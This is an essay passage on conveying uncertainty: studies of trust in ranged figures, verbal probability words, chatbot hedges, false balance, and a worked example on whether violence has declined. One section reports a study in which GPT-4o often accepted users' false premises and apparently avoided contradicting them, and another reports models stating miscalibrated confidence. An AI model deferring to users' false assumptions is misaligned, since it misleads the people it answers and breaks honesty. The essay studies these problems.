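*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, on whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust. In one of them, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and the rest read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. The difference between the figure alone and the range was not statistically significant.

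Pooling the four online experiments gives these effects, measured in standard deviations (0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large):

| Compared with giving no uncertainty | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" found the figure slightly less certain than those who saw only 3.9%, but they trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist just as much.

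The numerical and verbal versions in these experiments also differed in how much information they gave. From the range, readers could tell that the unemployment figure was unlikely to be off by more than 5 percent, while "somewhat higher or lower" let them imagine a much bigger error. People may mainly dislike doubt with no stated limit. Some loss of trust is also reasonable, since an uncertain number deserves less trust than a certain one. A single word can be too weak to notice. In another of the experiments, adding "estimated" before a figure didn't change how certain it seemed.

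People also disagree about what words for probability mean. The IPCC uses "likely" for probabilities above 66 percent and "very likely" for those above 90 percent. Budescu and colleagues gave lay readers in 24 countries eight sentences from one of its reports and asked what probabilities the writers had in mind. According to *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, readers gave figures closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. They would therefore underestimate the probability of a strong finding and overestimate that of a remote risk.

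Experts also differ in how they interpret "likely". *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took it to mean 50 percent or less, and one put it at 8 percent. Official scales differ as well. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three, in which "likely" covers 66 to 100 percent for the IPCC, 66 to 90 percent for the European Food Safety Authority and 60 to 90 percent for NATO.

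A fairly simple remedy is to put the number next to the word. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested this on 924 people, using sentences from US intelligence reports. They compared the range that each reader had in mind with the official one:

agreement = width of the overlap ÷ width of the two ranges combined

For example, if a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 percent and the official range is 5 to 20 percent, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an agreement of 53 percent. Average agreement was 32 percent when readers saw only the words and 66 percent when the numbers followed in brackets. Budescu's team used a different measure and found a smaller gain with the IPCC's sentences. Agreement averaged 27 percent with a link to a table of definitions and 40 percent with brackets. The IPCC's overlapping ranges may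 partly explain this, since its range for "likely" includes its whole range for "very likely".

A model should probably write "likely (about 80 percent)" rather than the word or the number alone. If the model's developer discourages unrequested percentages, as OpenAI's 2025 rules do, the model can use a familiar comparison, such as "only a little better than a coin toss".

### How people respond to hedges from chatbots

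People often consult chatbots, unlike statistical offices, to decide what to believe. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 Americans to rate 24 statements, half factual and half opinion, then read an AI answer about each one and rate the statement again. The answers varied in detail and in how confident they sounded. Hedged answers used phrases like "I'm not sure", confident ones used words like "undoubtedly", and the rest made plain statements.

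Detailed, plain answers changed beliefs most. Emphatic answers also moved people towards the AI's view, but persuaded fewer of them to switch sides. In 19 percent of cases, people moved away from the view in the answer. This was partly because people misread the answer, as the figure fell to 12 percent when the researchers used the side participants *thought* the AI had taken. People were more likely to move away when the answer was hedged. The AI was always right on factual statements, so people who moved away from its answers to those became less accurate.

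This experiment is good evidence against vague hedging, but its hedges were unrelated to the strength of the evidence, since a model was instructed to add them to correct answers. Telling readers which part of a claim is doubtful, and how doubtful, might work much better, but the experiment didn't test that.

The same hedge can also have different effects in different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the start of an AI answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on strongly worded answers 66 percent of the time in English and 79 percent in Japanese. To estimate how often such answers would mislead people, the researchers calculated

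risk = share of strong answers that people rely on × share of strong answers that are wrong

For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, this gives 0.66 × 0.11 = 0.07 in English and 0.79 × 0.15 = 0.12 in Japanese. GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese, but speakers took Japanese hedges less seriously than English ones. A developer therefore can't translate "I think" word for word and expect it to convey the same caution. Newer models may make fewer errors, but people's reading habits probably haven't changed much. The researchers also note that people rely on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones, so an answer with no stated level of confidence will usually sound certain.

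### Reporting both sides without false balance

An answer that mentions a disagreement can make the weaker side seem better supported than it is. Most experiments on this use climate change, where experts overwhelmingly agree. In three experiments by Imundo and a coauthor (2021), reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert agreement. This happened even when the consensus view appeared beside it, and whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise.

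Journalists can use *weight-of-evidence* reporting, in which they describe both positions but say where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies. The results are mixed. Northwestern University (2022), describing the same experiments, says that reminding readers of the consensus reduced the weight they gave to climate change deniers. In a study by Koehler, described in Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*, some readers saw only how many experts took each side, while others also read comments from the two sides. Those who read the comments were about a third less likely to believe there was a consensus, even though they had seen the same numbers.

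Quotations from each side can overshadow a count of experts because they are more vivid. Quoting a claim also repeats it, and *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* found that people give more credence to a claim they have met before, even one that conflicts with their views. A model should therefore explain why researchers disagree and avoid giving each side a slogan. For example, "Huge wars are so rare that a long peace could be luck" informs the user better than a quotation from Pinker followed by one from Taleb.

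Mentioning dissent sometimes lowers belief only slightly, however. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, people's belief in a scientific claim averaged 5.94 when an expert in the field disputed it and 6.24 when someone without that expertise did, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. The lessons from climate change also apply only partly to violence. Climate communicators can cite a single figure, that 97 percent of climate scientists agree, but no single figure could describe expert opinion on both homicide and war. An answer would exaggerate if it called the whole decline of violence either a consensus or controversial.

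### Three answers to one question

Suppose a user asks, "Has humanity become less violent?" A confident answer might read:

> Yes, violence has declined enormously. Prehistoric people were far more likely to die violently than we are, murder rates have plummeted since the Middle Ages, and the great powers no longer fight each other. States, trade and democracy caused the decline, which is why they are so worth defending.

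A cautious model might say only that experts disagree:

> Some experts, such as Steven Pinker, argue that violence has declined over the long run, while others question the data and methods behind that claim. The answer depends on how you define violence.

An answer that follows the five choices might read:

> Whether violence has declined depends on the kind of violence. Murder has almost certainly fallen, at least in Europe. An English person today is at least ten times less likely to be murdered than someone in the Middle Ages. The trend in war is less clear. The great powers haven't fought each other since the Korean War, but huge wars are so rare that this could be luck. I think there's about a 60 percent chance that large wars have really become less likely. Another great-power war would lower that estimate a lot, and several more decades without one would raise it. The years since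 2013 have been some of the deadliest since the Cold War. Evidence from before states existed is patchy. Farmers without states probably faced more violence than people do now, but the comparison with hunter-gatherers depends on how many killings left no mark on their bones. These are mostly risks per person, and the world has far more people now, so total killings may not have fallen. None of this affects whether violence is wrong, but it does affect how much credit modern governments deserve. Researchers also disagree about what caused the declines.

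The confident answer is right about the fall in murder and roughly right about the great powers, but it presents a guess about prehistory with the same certainty as findings from English court records. It also ends with a moral conclusion the user didn't ask for. Answering that experts disagree involves no false statements, but readers learn almost nothing from it and may think historians doubt that murder fell.

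A rough score makes the comparison more exact. Assume that the confident answer leaves a reader with a credence of 0.95 in every claim of decline, and that "experts disagree" leaves her at 0.5. The table uses the illustrative ranges and penalties from the earlier test set, so lower is better:

| Claim | Reasonable credence | Penalty for the confident answer | Penalty for "experts disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|
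| English homicide is less than a fifth of its level in 1300 | 0.97–1 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Stateless farmers died violently more often than people in the twentieth century | 0.7–0.9 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Large wars have started at a lower underlying rate since 1945 than before 1914 | 0.4–0.75 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Armed conflict has declined steadily since the Cold War | 0–0.05 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Total | | 0.85 | 0.46 |

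The confident answer does worse overall only because of the last claim, which it never states but a reader might infer. Without that claim, its total would be 0.04, compared with 0.26 for "experts disagree". So vagueness isn't a safe default, since it misleads readers most where the evidence is strongest.

Readers probably won't take in each part of the longer answer as written, though it would have no penalty if they did. Even with numbers in brackets, readers in Wintle's experiment only partly shared the official meaning. The longer answer is also about four times as long as either of the others.

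### When the user wants one sentence

Someone who asks for a short answer should still get the most important distinction:

> People in Europe are far less likely to be murdered than in the Middle Ages, but it's much less certain that large wars have become less likely.

This sentence keeps the split and gives each half its own level of confidence. It leaves out prehistory, the percentage and what would change the verdict, which the user can ask about. It also omits the moral point, which is fine because it draws no moral conclusion.

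If even that is too long, "Murder, yes; war, maybe" still works well. It's much more useful than "Yes, but it's debated," which is just as short but doesn't show the user which part is debated.

### Questions that assume the disputed fact

Users often build a disputed claim into a question, such as "Since violence has fallen, why do people feel so unsafe?" If a model explains only the feeling, its answer treats the claim as true without examining it.

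Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested how models handle false assumptions about the positions of German political parties. A direct question asked whether a party favoured a policy. A loaded question took the wrong answer for granted, for example by asking whether voters resented a party's opposition to border controls that it actually supported. The researchers put 882 loaded questions to each model three times:

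| Model | Accepted the false assumption | Unclear | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 21% | 38% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 31% | 48% | 21% |
| Mistral (7B) | 64% | 26% | 10% |

Ignorance explains only part of this. Even on facts where GPT-4o had answered all six direct questions correctly, it rejected the false assumption all three times in only 53 percent of cases. It also did better on direct questions when the right answer was yes (90 percent) than when it was no (64 percent), which suggests that it tends to avoid contradicting the user. People often avoid contradicting each other to be polite, and models may have learned this from human text.

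These models date from 2024, and two of them are small, so the exact rates are out of date. The test also has a gap that matters for disputed facts. The researchers analysed only false assumptions, so a model that objected to every question would have scored perfectly. With a disputed fact, neither acceptance nor rejection is right. A better approach is to restate the part of the assumption that holds, mention the doubt in a clause, and then answer:

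> Murder has fallen a lot in Europe over the centuries, though the trend in war is less clear. People may still feel unsafe because they compare the present with a few years ago, not with the Middle Ages.

The more a question relies on a disputed assumption, the more the model should say about it. If a user asks why people feel unsafe even though war has declined, one clause about the dispute is enough, because the feeling needs an explanation either way. If a user asks, "Since democracy ended war between great powers, shouldn't we spread it by force?", the model should discuss the causal claim first, because the argument fails if democracy wasn't the cause. It should also point out that the argument needs a moral premise about when force is justified. If the assumption is well established, such as the fall in English homicide, the model should just answer, since correcting a user who is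 right only annoys them.

### Whether models can produce such answers

A chatbot that searches the web often finds sources that conflict. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, studied this with questions about party positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash a passage stating a party's position, then removed it, blurred it, contradicted it or surrounded it with irrelevant text. Other language models judged whether each answer was faithful to the evidence, neutral and suitably certain. The average scores for Germany were:

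| Evidence given to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Clear | 97% |
| Missing | 86% |
| Vague | 85% |
| Contradictory | 80% |

Irrelevant text hardly affected the models' answers. When the evidence was vague, only 61 percent of answers mentioned this. When passages contradicted each other, answers from GPT and Qwen often repeated the position in whichever passage came first, while Claude's mentioned both positions without fully describing either. The preference for the first passage didn't appear in the Dutch test, so it may not be general. The answers also softened strong political language, which could make a harsh criticism of Pinker sound like a minor reservation.

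The scores are less certain than they look because no human checked the judges. But models seem to have most trouble with contradictory evidence, and a search about the risk of war will find some. A developer could test for this by giving a model Clauset's study and the Spagat team's study of conventional wars, then swapping their order and checking that the verdict stays the same.

Giving a graded verdict is also hard without good sources. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to rate more than 6,000 political claims on the six-point scale of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Standard models working from memory scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3, where 1 is perfect. With summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best reached about 0.9. However, the summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, so a model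 could do well by finding the right summary and copying its label. The result suggests that models can use a trusted source, but it is only weak evidence that they can weigh conflicting ones.

A well-organised answer can also contain badly calibrated numbers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a study in which models reported an average confidence of 94 percent regardless of how good their explanations were. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that hedges such as "I think" don't reliably match a model's internal confidence. The five choices can't correct such errors, but they can present them more clearly, which helps a little because a critic can dispute a figure such as "97 percent" more easily than a confident tone.

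### Objections

Evidence supports the objection that people don't read long qualifications. When Budescu's team offered readers a table explaining the IPCC's terms, the readers opened it only one time in eight. In Wintle's pilot study, only 4 of 12 people noticed that they could see definitions by hovering over a word.

It is best to state the doubt in the same sentence as the claim, where a reader can't easily skip it. Both teams found that numbers in brackets worked better than numbers a click away. The layout of longer answers can also help. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that picks out the doubtful parts of an answer, explains what is wrong with each and suggests what to do about it. In a test, 18 people checked answers more efficiently and with less effort using the tool than when they saw only confidence markers.

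But this reply works for only one or two doubts. A sentence with every caveat about hunter-gatherer skeletons would be unreadable, so the model has to judge which ones to drop. A user can also copy "murder has almost certainly fallen" into an essay and leave out "at least in Europe".

Others object that "60 percent" suggests a precision that nobody has. Wintle and colleagues note that many organisations prefer words for this reason. One answer is that a reader who sees "likely" still forms an idea of the probability, which may be 50 percent or 90. A number at least lets her know what probability the model is giving and use it in her own decisions, as Jeffrey wanted.

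Statisticians, however, calculate the range around an unemployment figure from a sample by a standard method, whereas a credence about the risk of war depends on what someone believed beforehand. In the earlier calculation from Clauset's counts, people who began at 0.2 and 0.5 could reasonably end at 0.42 and 0.75. A model could give a range of "somewhere between 40 and 75 percent", in the spirit of Betz's hedged findings, but readers may not notice how wide it is. When van der Bles and colleagues doubled or halved the range around the unemployment figure, it made no significant difference to how uncertain the figure seemed. The model should therefore state in words that the number is a judgement, and round it to "around 60 percent" rather than give "62 percent".

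The most serious worry is that admitting uncertainty will weaken a good cause. If people hear that the decline of war may be due to luck, they might lose faith in the institutions that are supposed to have caused it. The experiments on trust are fairly reassuring. One tested migration figures, a divisive subject in Britain, on a nationally representative sample of about 1,050 people. Those who disliked immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but the uncertainty affected them and the other participants in much the same way. Balance didn't seem to reduce trust in chatbots either. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports average trust of 5.49 in a balanced chatbot, 5.17 in one that agreed with users and 4.56 in one that opposed them, though the groups were small. People who also value courts and democracy for other reasons should barely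 change their minds about them.

However, none of these studies measured whether people became less willing to defend an institution, which is a separate question from whether they trust a source. Van der Bles and colleagues also never found that admitting uncertainty increased trust, so candour has no immediate reward. An honest chatbot may lose an argument to a plain, detailed and one-sided article, the most persuasive style in Wu's experiment. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites a finding that people's willingness to accept AI advice depends more on the accuracy they have observed than on how confident the advice sounds, which should favour honest systems in the long run. But users will probably never find out whether a chatbot was right about the risk of war, as they can with a weather forecast. The main reason for candour is that the user asked what is true, and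 developers shouldn't expect it to earn extra trust.
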